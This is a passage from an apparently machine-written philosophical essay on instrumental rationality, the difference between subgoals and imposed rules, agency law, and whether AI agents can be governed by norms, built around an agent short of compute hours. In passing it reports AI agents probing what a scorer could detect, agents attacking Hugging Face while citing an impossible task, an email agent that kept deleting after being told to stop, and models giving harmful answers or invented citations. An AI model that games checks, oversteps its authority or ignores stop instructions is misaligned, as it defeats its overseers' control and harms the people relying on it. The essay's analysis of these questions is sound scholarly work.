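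Raz also doubts that failing to take the means is a special kind of irrationality. *Instrumental Rationality* (2007), a blog post, quotes his example of a teacher who believes he ought to care how well he teaches but doesn't care. Another teacher does care and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but never writes any. Both are weak-willed, though the first teacher fails before he gets to choosing means. Raz therefore thinks the same weakness can affect both our choice of ends and our pursuit of means.

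Raz does leave room for what Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, summarises as virtues of agency, which are dispositions that generally help us achieve what we set out to do. An agent that keeps leaving forms blank would lack one of these dispositions, and that would be a good reason to retrain or replace it even if it had violated no requirement.

### Whether coherence gives an agent a reason

*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of Niko Kolodny's wider doubt about coherence. In *Why be rational?* (2005), Kolodny argues that we have no reason to comply with rational requirements as such. He thinks that some of these requirements have narrow scope, so a reason to comply with them would bring back bootstrapping. He also finds it unclear what such a reason could be, and observes that we don't usually treat rational requirements as reasons when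 we decide what to do.

He explains the apparent authority of these requirements with what he calls the transparency account. When we tell people that it would be irrational not to take a means, we point out what they already believe they have reason to do. The pressure they feel comes from that belief, which may be false. If the simulation agent believes it has good reason to get the hours, then in calling it irrational we remind it of its own view. On this account, the subgoal only seems to bind the agent. An agent that had goals and made forecasts but had no beliefs about reasons would presumably not feel even this pressure.

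Kolodny's account has trouble with agents that become coherent in the wrong way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up this intention. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she thinks is necessary for killing him. She is acting against her own judgement about her reasons, yet she now seems to meet a standard that she didn't meet before. If so, that standard must be something other than following her beliefs about reasons.

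Philosophers have tried to supply the reason that Kolodny can't find. Jonathan Way points to waste, since someone who intends an end but not the means spends effort monitoring progress toward an end they won't reach. The simulation agent could use up its 100 hours on runs that it can't complete. But not every case involves waste, since the agent might produce useful partial results. Michael Bratman holds that we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that self-government includes coherence between ends and means. This would give the agent a reason only if self-government had some value for it. Alex Worsnip proposes that we have reason to rule out incoherent combinations when we deliberate, simply because doing so is fitting, though a sceptic might ask why it is fitting.

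It may also be possible to keep the standard and give up the claim about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which incoherence shows only that an agent isn't functioning well, and implies nothing about what it ought to do. On this view, the agent that leaves its form blank is defective in roughly the way a slow clock is. If a norm is any standard by which conduct can be correct or incorrect, this still counts as one. It also seems the easiest to apply to an AI agent, because it doesn't require the agent to care about anything. But like the slow clock, an agent that fails to pursue a useful subgoal wouldn't have disobeyed anyone.

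### Giving up the goal

If an agent can escape the wide requirement by giving up its goal, does rationality ever require it to keep the goal? Bostrom's list of shared subgoals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent that stops caring about something is less likely to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can be fully rational about means and still give up its goals.

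Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply whatever an agent's final goals are. Suppose the simulation agent takes all the right steps on Monday, then on Tuesday gives up the goal of finishing. It does nothing more to finish, but it never fails to take a required means while it has the goal. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but deny that means-rationality requires keeping the goal.

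In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic argues that an agent who gives up a goal makes its mistake when it decides to do so. The critic adapts one of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. If she decides not to press it, the critic says, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing to do something she must do to get one.

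Southan and colleagues answer this kind of objection with an exception. It is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will later need for your goal, but they say this doesn't hold when that thing is the goal itself, because you will no longer have the goal when you fail to achieve it. The critic replies that the irrationality lies in not taking a necessary means, whether or not you later fail at a goal you still have.

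The critic seems to be right about Marian. While she still intends to finish the wall, she believes she will finish only if she decides to press the button, and she doesn't decide to press it. This is incoherent on both the narrow and the wide reading. But an agent that gives up its goal outright doesn't ever have to be in this position, because the goal is gone as soon as the agent decides to give it up. The timing argument is therefore stronger for an agent that abandons its goal than for one that knowingly lets it lapse.

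Other commenters object that many agents have preferences about the future. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and wants as many paperclips as possible over two days. If it keeps this goal, it will make 20. If it switches its goal to baking cakes after the first day, it will make only 10. The agent judges both days by the goal it has now, so it has a clear reason not to switch.

The result changes if the agent judges each day by the goal it will have on that day. With 10 paperclips on the first day and 10 cakes on the second, it scores 20, the same as if it hadn't switched. If it could bake 50 cakes in a day, it would score 60 by switching. One commenter points out that an agent that judges this way would want to change to very easy goals immediately. Southan denies that the argument assumes such an agent, and claims only that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't frustrate any goal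 it still has, even if it gains nothing from the change.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, his post about the paper, Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that protect themselves in this way. But he says the paper targets only the claim that instrumental rationality alone leads agents to keep their goals. Appealing to preferences about the future requires assuming something about what AI systems will want, and the convergence thesis was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

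This is a fair defence of the paper, but it leaves developers with much the same practical problem. They want agents that can work on a task for days, and an agent that assesses its whole plan by its present goal is well suited to that. Such an agent has a reason to keep its goal even if means-rationality in general doesn't require it to.

The strength of that reason also depends on what else the agent wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals taken together. If the simulation agent wants to finish by Friday and to respect the other team's allocation but can't do both, giving up the deadline may serve its goals better overall.

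The timing argument also assumes that irrationality has to happen at a particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. For example, an agent might apply for more hours every Monday and give up its task every Tuesday, before it has run anything. It never neglects a means to a goal it has at the time, but after a month it has finished nothing. If Tenenbaum is right, the agent can be irrational over the month without being irrational on any one day.

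## How a subgoal differs from an imposed rule

Suppose it is irrational for the simulation agent to keep its deadline and leave the form blank. The agent then "must" get 60 more hours, and it also "must" not take them from another team. These two uses of "must" could appear on neighbouring lines of the agent's plan and look alike. Von Wright's *Norm and Action* gives a way to compare them part by part.

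### The parts of a command

Von Wright uses "prescription" for a command, permission or prohibition that one agent gives to another. In *The Analysis of Norms* he divides a prescription into six parts. The character is whether something ought to be done, may be done or must not be done, and the content is what ought to, may or must not be done. The condition of application is what must be true for someone to have an opportunity to do it. For example, the window must be open before anyone can obey "close the window". The authority gives the prescription, the subject receives it, and the occasion is the time or times it covers.

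The authority also has to make every prescription known to the subject, which he calls promulgation, and back it with a sanction. He doesn't count either requirement as a part of the prescription.

| | The ban on other teams' hours | The subgoal of 60 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Must not | Must |
| Content | Charging jobs to another team's account | Getting 60 more hours |
| Condition of application | The agent could charge a job to such an account | The agent has some way to get more hours |
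| Authority | The research group | Nobody, or the agent itself |
| Subject | The agent | The agent |
| Occasion | Every job, until the group lifts the ban | This task, before Friday |
| Promulgation | The group's written instruction | The agent's discovery that it is short |
| Sanction | Any penalty the group attaches, such as losing the remaining hours | None, though the agent will miss the deadline |

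Von Wright uses "norm-kernel" for a norm's character, content and condition of application, which he thinks prescriptions share with most other kinds of norm. These three parts fit the subgoal about as well as they fit the ban. The clearest difference is in the authority. If an agent condensed its notes into a list of things it must and must not do, it would keep the kernels but lose track of where they came from, so it could no longer tell which ones the group had the power to lift.

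A subgoal and an imposed rule also begin and end differently. Von Wright argues in *Norms Language and Truth* that a prescription can't exist until somebody expresses it, even if only with a gesture or a traffic light. The shortage behind the subgoal existed before anyone mentioned it. The subgoal would lapse if the group cancelled the simulations, but the ban would still apply to the agent's next task.

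The ban is also a rule in a stricter sense than the order to finish. The English jurist John Austin held in 1832 that a master who tells a servant to get up at a certain hour tomorrow gives only a command, but that he lays down a rule if he tells the servant to get up at that hour every day until further orders. Von Wright agrees, and he treats a period with a deadline as a single occasion, so "Finish the simulations by Friday" is a one-off command.

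### A fact, a piece of advice and an order

Somebody who says that the agent must get 60 more hours could mean any of these:

- Unless the agent gets 60 more hours, the simulations will not finish by Friday.
- If you want to finish by Friday, you must get 60 more hours.
- Get 60 more hours.

The top line is a statement of fact, which von Wright calls "anankastic", from the Greek for necessity. Its truth doesn't depend on whether anybody wants the simulations. The middle line is a technical norm, which states what someone must do to achieve an end they already have, and the last line is a command.

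If the arithmetic is wrong and the simulations need only 90 hours, the technical norm loses its basis because the statement of fact behind it is false. A command to get 60 more hours would still remain in force, however pointless, until the group withdrew it. If the arithmetic were right and the group withdrew the command, the agent would be 60 hours short anyway.

Von Wright is less certain about what a technical norm is. In *On Norms In General* he says it neither describes nor prescribes, and he later admits that its relation to truth is unclear to him. In *'Good' and 'Must'*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, he treats it as a compressed practical syllogism in which only the conclusion resembles a command. A person who tells the agent about the 60 hours would normally be informing or advising it, which involves no threat.

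An imposed rule can also start out as somebody's subgoal. Von Wright describes a person who can achieve his end only if somebody else does a certain thing, and who finds that only an order will get it done. Giving the order is then a necessary means to his end. The research group may have reasoned this way if it wanted to stay on good terms with the other teams and expected the agent to use their hours unless told not to. But the ban applies whether or not the agent shares the group's reason for it, while the subgoal depends on the agent having the goal of finishing.

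### Commands that begin with "if"

Von Wright distinguishes technical norms from hypothetical norms, which are conditional commands such as "if it starts raining, shut the window". The two can look alike because both contain an "if". He thinks that Kant failed to distinguish them, and that this weakened Kant's ethics.

In *Deontic Logic*, a later chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright explains the difference by asking what the "if" applies to. Someone who receives the order about the window on a dry morning is already under it, and the rain is part of what the order covers. In a technical norm, the "if" determines whether there is an "ought" at all. If O means "it ought to be that", C is a circumstance that may arise, E is an end and M is a means, the two look like this:

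- Conditional command: O(M in case C)
- Technical norm: if the agent wants E, then O(M)

On the cluster, a conditional command might be "if a job is going to overrun, tell the administrators". This command applies to an agent with a small task even though it has nothing to report. But the agent isn't required to get 60 more hours, because it has no goal that depends on them.

The formula for the technical norm resembles the narrow reading of Kant's principle, so it is open to the bootstrapping objection too. Von Wright can avoid the objection only if the "ought" in a technical norm means no more than "this is what your end requires".

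A command can also depend on what somebody wants. Von Wright's example, "should you want to climb that peak consult him first", can be a real order even if consulting the man does nothing to help the climb. Likewise, the group could tell the agent to write to its director before seeking extra hours, although the director has none to give. An agent that mistook this rule for a technical norm, or advice about means to an end, would skip the message once it learned that the director couldn't help.

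### Whether an agent can give itself orders

The table leaves open whether the agent could be the authority for its own subgoal. Von Wright allows self-commands only in a secondary sense. In *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, he compares the conclusion of a practical syllogism, which he calls an autonomous norm, to a real command. In this analogy, the agent's understanding of the link between means and end takes the place of promulgation, and the unpleasantness of failing to get what it wanted resembles a punishment.

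The analogy between a subgoal and an imposed rule fails for disobedience. Someone who receives an order can disobey it and risk the penalty. But an autonomous norm, as von Wright defines it, consists in the agent's setting itself to do what its wants and beliefs require, so an agent that never does this has no autonomous norm to disobey. He does think that setting out and then failing through weakness or carelessness is something like disobedience. People sometimes punish themselves for such lapses to strengthen their will.

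Korsgaard's objection that a principle we can't violate can't guide us seems to apply here too. An agent could still carry out its plan carelessly, but von Wright's autonomous norm gives no grounds for criticising it for failing to form one.

Kant gives self-legislation a much larger role. In the *Groundwork* he argues that the moral law binds rational beings because their own reason gives it to them. If it came only from an outside power, they would need a further interest, such as fear or hope of reward, to obey it. Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. Kant considered this difficulty in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) and answered that a person gives the law as a purely rational being and is subject to it as a being who also lives in the natural world. The law must also be one that people could will for everybody, so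 they cannot choose whatever law suits them.

Even Kant would not count the subgoal as a law that the agent gives itself. When I ought to do one thing only because I want another, he says, the object I want gives the law to my will. He calls this heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, so what von Wright calls an autonomous norm is heteronomous in Kant's vocabulary. The two disagree about whether people can literally make laws for themselves, but neither thinks that working out a means is an example. A better candidate would be an agent that left other teams' hours alone even without a ban, on the grounds that allocations would be worthless if everybody who ran short took somebody else's.

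### Being obliged and having an obligation

Austin defined a command by its sanction. In a passage von Wright quotes, he says a command differs from other wishes in "the power and the purpose of the party commanding to inflict an evil" if the other party disregards the wish. Von Wright accepts this, and in *Norms and Existence* he draws some odd conclusions from it. Adults can seldom command one another, because they are about equally able to harm each other, whereas a blackmailer does command his victim. On this view, if the group can't threaten the simulation agent with anything that works on it as a threat, the group has written down a prohibition but hasn't succeeded in giving the agent one.

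The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this picture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman tells you to hand over your money, you may be obliged to do it, but you don't have an obligation to. "Obliged" describes your beliefs and motives, because you hand over the money to avoid being shot. An obligation doesn't depend on them, so a man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he is sure nobody will ever catch him. Hart thought an obligation requires a social rule that people consider important and insist on.

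Hart explains what following a rule adds to a pattern of behaviour by imagining an observer who learns from watching traffic that cars usually stop when the light turns red. The observer takes the red light as a sign that drivers will stop, while the drivers take it as a signal to stop. They criticise people who drive on and accept criticism when they do it themselves. Hart calls the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. For someone who takes it, breaking a rule is a reason for punishment and doesn't merely make punishment likely.

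Hart also argued that many laws aren't orders backed by threats. A law about making wills gives people a power they would otherwise lack, and a will without witnesses is void, but nobody is punished for it. Legislators can pass laws that bind themselves. Austin's theory can't easily explain how a new monarch can make law on her first day, before anybody is in the habit of obeying her.

The subgoal's "must" is closer to being obliged. It describes what the agent's goal and beliefs push it to do, and it would disappear if those changed. But an agent can treat an imposed rule the same way. The ExploitGym agents that tried to find out what the scorer could detect treated the ban on other methods mainly as something that affected their chances of passing. The few agents that refused to join the attack because it was unethical at least wrote as though they took the internal point of view.

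Hart thought that only a legal system's officials have to take that point of view, by accepting its basic rules as common standards. Ordinary citizens may obey for any reason. By analogy, the ban could be a genuine rule among the people who run and share the cluster even if the agent treats it only as an obstacle. That would not settle whether the agent itself can have an obligation under the ban.

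The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen kept the sanction in the definition of a legal norm but didn't rely on fear. Tusseau explains in *Hans Kelsen's Allgemeine Theorie der Normen and Power-Conferring Norms* that, in Kelsen's original formula, officials of the state ought to use coercion if certain conditions are met. A law against theft is then mainly an instruction to officials, and theft is the condition that triggers it. If we rewrote the ban this way, it would become "if an agent charges another team's account, the administrators ought to cancel its remaining hours". The norm now binds the administrators, and the agent appears only in the condition.

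Kelsen's view is attractive to anyone who doubts that an AI agent can receive a command, because on this view a norm can exist without the agent fearing or even understanding it. The view also gives a clear reason not to count the subgoal as a norm, since no administrator ought to penalise the agent just because it neglected to seek more hours.

Hart objected that Kelsen's formula hides what rules are for. A fine and a tax can both be instructions to officials to collect the same amount from people who do a certain thing, but only the fine implies that they shouldn't have done it. An agent that knew only Kelsen's version of the ban could reasonably conclude that it may use another team's account as long as it accepts the loss of its hours.

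### Whether authority passes from the end to the means

The group never ordered the agent to get 60 more hours, but it did order the agent to finish by Friday. Someone might argue that this order also gives the group's authority to whatever finishing requires.

Von Wright's logic gives this argument only limited support. In *Deontic Logic* he points out that an order to open a window and shut a door entails only an order to open the window if there is also an open door to shut. So even if the group had ordered the agent to get 60 more hours and run the simulations, that order would not have covered getting the hours once the simulations could no longer run.

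Prohibitions can also pass from a means to an end. Von Wright proves that if doing A without B is forbidden, and B is also forbidden, then A is forbidden in any situation where B is possible. Suppose the cluster's rules forbid running a job without charging it to an account that has hours left, and the only such account belongs to the other team. The ban on charging that team then amounts to a ban on running the job. We can't tell from the logic alone whether the group should give up the deadline or the ban.

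There may also be no valid order. Von Wright holds that nobody can command a person to do something they are unable to do. If a soldier can't swim, an officer can't punish him for disobeying an order to swim across a river. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave "task impossible" as a reason for going on. If it was right, then on this view it may have had no order that could authorize the attack. But von Wright means a general ability, so an agent that can usually break into software might still be under an order to break into a particular program that it can't.

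In a hierarchy of people, authority passes down through what the last chapter of *Norm and Action* calls a competence norm, which is a permission to issue norms of a certain kind. In *Norms of higher order* (1983), von Wright describes such norms as transmitting a superior's will through a subordinate. The group could authorise the simulation agent to give instructions to other agents. But somebody has to grant that authority, and the agent doesn't acquire it just because hours are short. The group also can't pass on authority over other teams' allocations, because it has none.

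The order to finish might still permit some means that it doesn't mention. Von Wright distinguishes weak permission, where the authority hasn't forbidden an act, from strong permission, where the authority has decided to allow it or allows it by implication. He thinks we need the distinction because people keep inventing new kinds of act that no authority could have considered. Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, disputes his view that permission is more than the absence of an obligation. If Ross is right, an agent that finds an unforeseen route to its goal has all the permission there is, while on von Wright's view it has only weak permission. An authority can rule out weak permission by forbidding every act it hasn't strongly permitted, which is roughly how the University of Arizona treats jobs submitted by AI agents.

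Courts have long faced a similar question in agency law, where an agent is somebody who acts on behalf of a principal. The agent's authority usually extends beyond what the principal spells out. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law, this implied authority includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives and the principal's instructions.

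In the 1990 Kentucky case *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, a church hired Bill Hogan to paint its building. He brought in his brother to help with a hard-to-reach section, and the brother fell from a ladder and claimed compensation as the church's employee. The court found that Hogan had implied authority to hire his brother, because the job needed a second person and the church had let him do so before. By the same reasoning, the order to finish by Friday would authorise the simulation agent to apply for more hours. This is only an analogy, since the *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent.

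Implied authority depends on what the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants, and an explicit ban usually makes that clear. In the English case *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead*, Lord Denning gave the example of a managing director whose board forbids him to order goods worth more than £500. The director has no actual authority to place a larger order, even if his job would normally include it. (A supplier who doesn't know about the limit may still be able to hold the company to the contract, but only because the company made the director appear to have authority.) Likewise, the group's ban means the simulation agent has no implied authority to charge another team, even if it has no other way to finish.

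An agent's authority would have limits even without the ban. According to the comments to the *Restatement*, an agent should not assume that a principal wants it to commit crimes or harm other people unlawfully. It is less clear whether the agent may spend the group's money on a commercial provider. That spending could be incidental to the task if the cost is small and the group has paid such bills before, but otherwise the agent should ask.

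The law sometimes gives a person authority to act for someone else because the act is necessary. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody came to collect a horse from a station, so the railway paid a stable to look after it and later recovered the cost from the owner. But in *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed load of tomatoes that was going bad, and had to pay damages because it could have contacted the owner first. An AI agent that can message the group can nearly always ask before it acts, as the company in *Springer* could have, so necessity would rarely give it authority.

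If the agent has no permitted way to finish, it can still tell the group so. Under the *Restatement*, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know. A message on Tuesday would leave the group time to ask the other team for its unused hours.

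## Whether an AI agent can be governed by norms at all

The church's painter could exceed his authority because he could understand its limits. Comparing the simulation agent with him assumes that the agent can also be subject to a rule, which not everyone accepts.

### Acting in accordance with a rule and following it

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the classic discussion of what following a rule involves. A teacher trains a pupil to continue series of numbers and tests him up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to keep adding 2 past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Everything he wrote before 1000 fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". His earlier work fit the teacher's rule even though he wasn't following it.

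An agent's record is weak evidence of which rule it follows, for the same reason. If the simulation agent has stayed off other teams' accounts in all of its last 100 tasks, its record fits both "never use another team's hours" and "never use another team's hours while that team is running jobs". We would learn which rule it follows only when it came across an idle account.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's example into a sceptical argument in 1982, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. In Kripke's version, a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers so far fit both addition and "quaddition", a made-up operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 right and 5 wrong. The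 sceptic doesn't accept that she was disposed to answer 125 as the relevant fact, because it concerns what she would answer, and the question is what she ought to answer.

Looking inside a machine doesn't obviously help us identify its mistakes. Wittgenstein points out that the parts of a real machine can bend, break off or melt. We can say that a damaged adding machine gives wrong answers only if we already know what it was supposed to compute, and we can't learn that from its movements alone. Similarly, engineers who found the mechanism that keeps the agent off other accounts could predict its behaviour, but they would need the group's rule to tell a mistake from correct conduct.

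The sceptic's argument applies to people too, so it can't show that machines are worse off. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". Wittgenstein's remarks suggest that the difference between following a rule and merely reacting lies in what people do together. Training explains how somebody came to react to a signpost, but he says that a person goes by a signpost only if there is a custom of using signposts. He also says that nobody can obey a rule privately, because otherwise thinking you were obeying it would be the same as obeying it.

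*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models. A machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following it means being part of a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. It isn't clear that an AI agent fails this test. The cluster's administrators check jobs and object to some of them. Wittgenstein describes teaching a pupil through agreement, rejection and encouragement, which also describes training a model on feedback fairly well.

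*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that started with no language and developed their own signals for a shared task. Each signal encoded the sender's state, and the receiver's success or failure gave an outside check on whether the signal was correct. The paper claims that this meets the criteria for what Wittgenstein called a language-game. But it also says that whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in line with it depends on one's philosophical commitments, since the structural facts are the same either way.

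### What would count as evidence

Someone who follows a rule can usually cite it as a reason, apply it to new cases and accept correction. We can check whether a machine does each of these.

Citing a rule is the weakest evidence that the rule governs an agent, because an agent can write down a reason that has no effect on what it does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes stated the limit on their authority and carried on. If an agent has been banned from using an account, a better test is to remove the ban and see whether the agent then uses it. If it still doesn't, the ban wasn't the reason it avoided the account.

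*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests new cases with a control of this kind. The researchers told models that certain rare pairs of letters were the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story of about 20 sentences in it. Merely seeing unusual letters might lead to unusual output, so in another condition the models saw the pairs without an instruction to use them. When all the output was counted, the effect of the instruction could be distinguished from that of mere exposure in four of the five models, but not reliably in Llama. Exposure alone had some effect on every model, so none behaved like an ideal rule-follower, for whom only the instruction would matter.

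How an agent responds to correction matters because the deviant pupil doesn't understand the teacher's objection. Suppose an administrator tells the simulation agent that idle accounts also belong to other teams. If the agent then leaves alone an idle storage folder that nobody mentioned, it has learned more than a single prohibition. Yue's email agent did much worse, since it kept deleting after she told it to stop. But passing all these tests shows only how an agent behaves, and some philosophers want more than that.

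### Sarma's two conditions

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems built by optimisation can't be norm-responsive, however well they behave. The paper is a single-author preprint presented as a formal proof, so its steps need checking.

Sarma uses "rule" to mean an explicit constraint, such as "do not output X", which developers can program, filter or train into a system. She uses "norm" to mean a standard that also covers situations nobody listed, such as not asserting things without enough evidence. The ban on other teams' hours is a rule in this sense, and the norm behind it might be that one shouldn't take what others are entitled to.

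She sets two conditions for a system to be governed by norms. It must hold some boundaries that it will not trade for anything else, which she calls incommensurability. It must also be able to stop when one of those boundaries is threatened, even if carrying on has the highest expected value. She calls this ability apophatic responsiveness.

Sarma argues that an agent needs the ability to stop because it can be overloaded. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing capacity, so its attention and judgement will sometimes fail, and it needs something to detect the failure. A monitor that works by reasoning would rely on the capacity that may have failed, so it would need another monitor to check it, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that the alarm must interrupt the system directly, as pain makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove. She contrasts an autopilot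 that keeps computing the best course from contradictory instrument readings with a pilot who stops because continuing is impermissible.

She then argues that training on human feedback rules out both conditions. Raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to turn their preferences into a single score, and training adjusts the first model to raise that score. Because the method uses a single score, accuracy, politeness and safety have to go on the same scale. If accuracy adds 100 points and a satisfied user adds 10, the system will give up accuracy once doing so gains 101 points from satisfaction. Likewise, a penalty of 100 for charging another team would hold the simulation agent back only while meeting the deadline added fewer than 100 points. The system can't stop, either, because a maximiser treats a forbidden act as just an option with a low score and moves on to the next-best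 one.

### Whether a reward-trained system maximises reward

Sarma's proof covers systems in which maximising an objective determines every change of state. A language model trained with rewards isn't necessarily such a system. The reward is used to adjust the model during training, but the finished model normally runs without computing any reward. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks one, often partly at random. The most probable text may not be what the raters would have scored highest.

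One of Sarma's own replies shows the difficulty. Critics may say that people optimise too, since evolution shaped them to reproduce. She answers that evolution produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", meaning that people act on mechanisms that once served fitness, without tracking fitness from moment to moment. We could say the same of a trained model, since training kept the dispositions that earned reward and the running model acts on them. It might leave other teams' accounts alone out of habit, even where using them would have earned more reward.

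She could reply that a model has nothing beyond its learned dispositions that could stop them. That may be true, but someone would have to examine models to show it, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics of reward. Her argument fits a planning program better, because a program that scores every possible plan and picks the best one does maximise something when it runs, however its designers built it.

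The same gap weakens her answer to people who expect norm-responsiveness to emerge in larger models. She says liquidity can emerge from water molecules because nothing about the molecules contradicts it, whereas a system can't both maximise on a single scale and have boundaries it won't trade away. That answer holds only if the running system does maximise on a single scale.

### Boundaries on a single scale

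Even a true maximiser can have a boundary that it never knowingly crosses. If finishing by Friday earns the agent at most 50 points and charging another team loses it 100, every plan that breaks the ban scores −50 or less, while doing nothing scores 0. In Sarma's example, the agent sacrifices accuracy because satisfaction can rise to 101. If designers cap the agent's possible gain below the penalty, breaking the ban is never worthwhile.

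Sarma would say that this is still only a heavily weighted preference, and she rejects even an infinite penalty because it belongs to the logic of maximising. But then her condition concerns why a system doesn't trade something away, rather than what it would trade, and two systems could have different reasons without ever acting differently.

Her worry is stronger when the agent is uncertain. If it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that an account belongs to another team, the expected penalty is 10 points, and a plan worth 50 points still nets 40. At 60 per cent, the plan nets −10 and the agent leaves the account alone. So the penalty can fail to protect the boundary when the agent is unsure, as real agents often are.

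Designers could instead rank the objectives. The agent would first compare plans by whether they break the ban, and consider the deadline only when plans are equal on that point. Any permitted plan would then beat every forbidden one, however late it finished. Sarma objects that such a ranking hides an exchange rate, because the system has to decide when it has done enough on the first objective to move on to the second. A yes-or-no ban requires no such decision, but she has a point if the first objective is to keep the risk of a violation as low as possible. The agent might then spend the whole week cutting that risk from 0.01 to 0.009 per cent unless its designers let it ignore small differences. The size of the difference they choose would act as an exchange rate, since it sets how much extra risk the agent will accept to finish sooner.

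Sarma says that a hard constraint, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, is external management, and that needing one confirms that the optimiser can't govern itself. She adds that no finite list of blocked outputs can capture an open-ended standard, which seems right. But an AI agent consists of a model and the software around it. If that software checks the account before it submits each job, the check is part of the agent, even though it is outside the model. Sarma concedes elsewhere that it is an open question, for each design, whether a component that doesn't optimise could supply the missing capacity. Her proof may therefore leave out many of the agents that people use.

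Sarma rules out the possibility that an AI system gets the capacity from the people who work with it. A microscope contributes to a diagnosis, but the physician bears all the responsibility for it. Sarma thinks a person who works with an AI system likewise bears all the responsibility for the result.

### Whether people meet the conditions

Most of the norms people live by do give way to others. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, recalls an example from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Ross who wrote *Directives and Norms*). Someone can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The duty to keep the promise is real, but a stronger duty overrides it. If being overridden showed that a norm didn't exist, people would have no duty to keep promises.

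Sarma requires only that some boundaries be absolute, and many people would say they have a few. But people also give up such boundaries under pressure. Millière describes how time pressure, heavy workloads and distress make people fall back on their first reactions. Fraudsters exploit this by posing as a colleague with an urgent deadline, so that an employee's duty to help conflicts with the duty to protect confidential information.

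Sarma thinks a person who gives in to pressure still has the capacity to stop but fails to use it, whereas an AI system gives in by mathematical necessity. She also says that a system that yields under enough reward pressure has no categorical boundaries, but many people would fail that test too. She has to rely on her claim about how AI systems work to treat them differently from people, because she accepts that no outside observer can confirm that anyone, even a person, has the inner alarm.

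The alarm is also hard to imagine in detail, because it has to recognise violations in situations nobody foresaw, and do so without reasoning. People pull their hands off a hot stove without judgement, but an agent needs some judgement to notice that an unfamiliar account belongs to another team. An alarm that doesn't reason can also fail, so it isn't obvious that it ends the regress of monitors.

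Critics have asked for evidence that people have such a mechanism. Sarma replies that she is describing what norm-governance must involve, and that demanding proof amounts to declaring norm-governance impossible. That doesn't follow, because someone can believe that people respond to norms but doubt that they do so through this mechanism.

Sarma's reply to functionalists, who hold that a system which behaves just like an agent is one, is better. She points out that a courtroom recording and a witness can produce the same true statement, but only the witness has obligations to uphold or violate. Matching outputs therefore aren't enough to make a system an agent. Korsgaard's argument that a principle must be possible to violate points to the same conclusion. But unlike a recording, an AI agent can answer questions and change its statement when it learns something new.

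She also considers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may treat a system as an agent when this helps us predict it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it said they were. Treating it as a witness who would vouch only for what it had checked led to a bad prediction. This is good evidence about that chatbot and citations, but weaker evidence about whether a current agent will respect a ban on a cluster.

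### A weakness that training might repair

Millière reaches a less sweeping conclusion than Sarma from similar failures. He argues that training on human preferences gives language models shallow dispositions to be helpful, honest and harmless. When these conflict, the model follows whichever one the wording of the request activates more strongly, without deliberating about which matters more. Developers can train the model to resist a known trick, but somebody soon finds another.

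Reasoning models didn't solve the problem in Millière's tests. A safety concern sometimes appeared in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, which then produced the harmful answer anyway. Millière holds that to deliberate about norms, a system must at least reliably detect conflicts between them, judge how much each norm matters in the situation, resolve the conflict on that basis, and act on the result.

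By these requirements, the agent that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" before continuing its attack did better than a model that follows the strongest cue without noticing a conflict. Like a person who goes along with a crowd, it failed mainly in how it weighed the considerations.

Millière thinks that better training could help. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to refer to the relevant safety policies as it reasons, and a judge model given the policies then scores its answers. With this method, o1 blocked more harmful requests and refused fewer legitimate ones, though some attacks still worked. Both o1 and R1 are old models, so his examples are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it still does.

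### Norms as part of an agent's decisions

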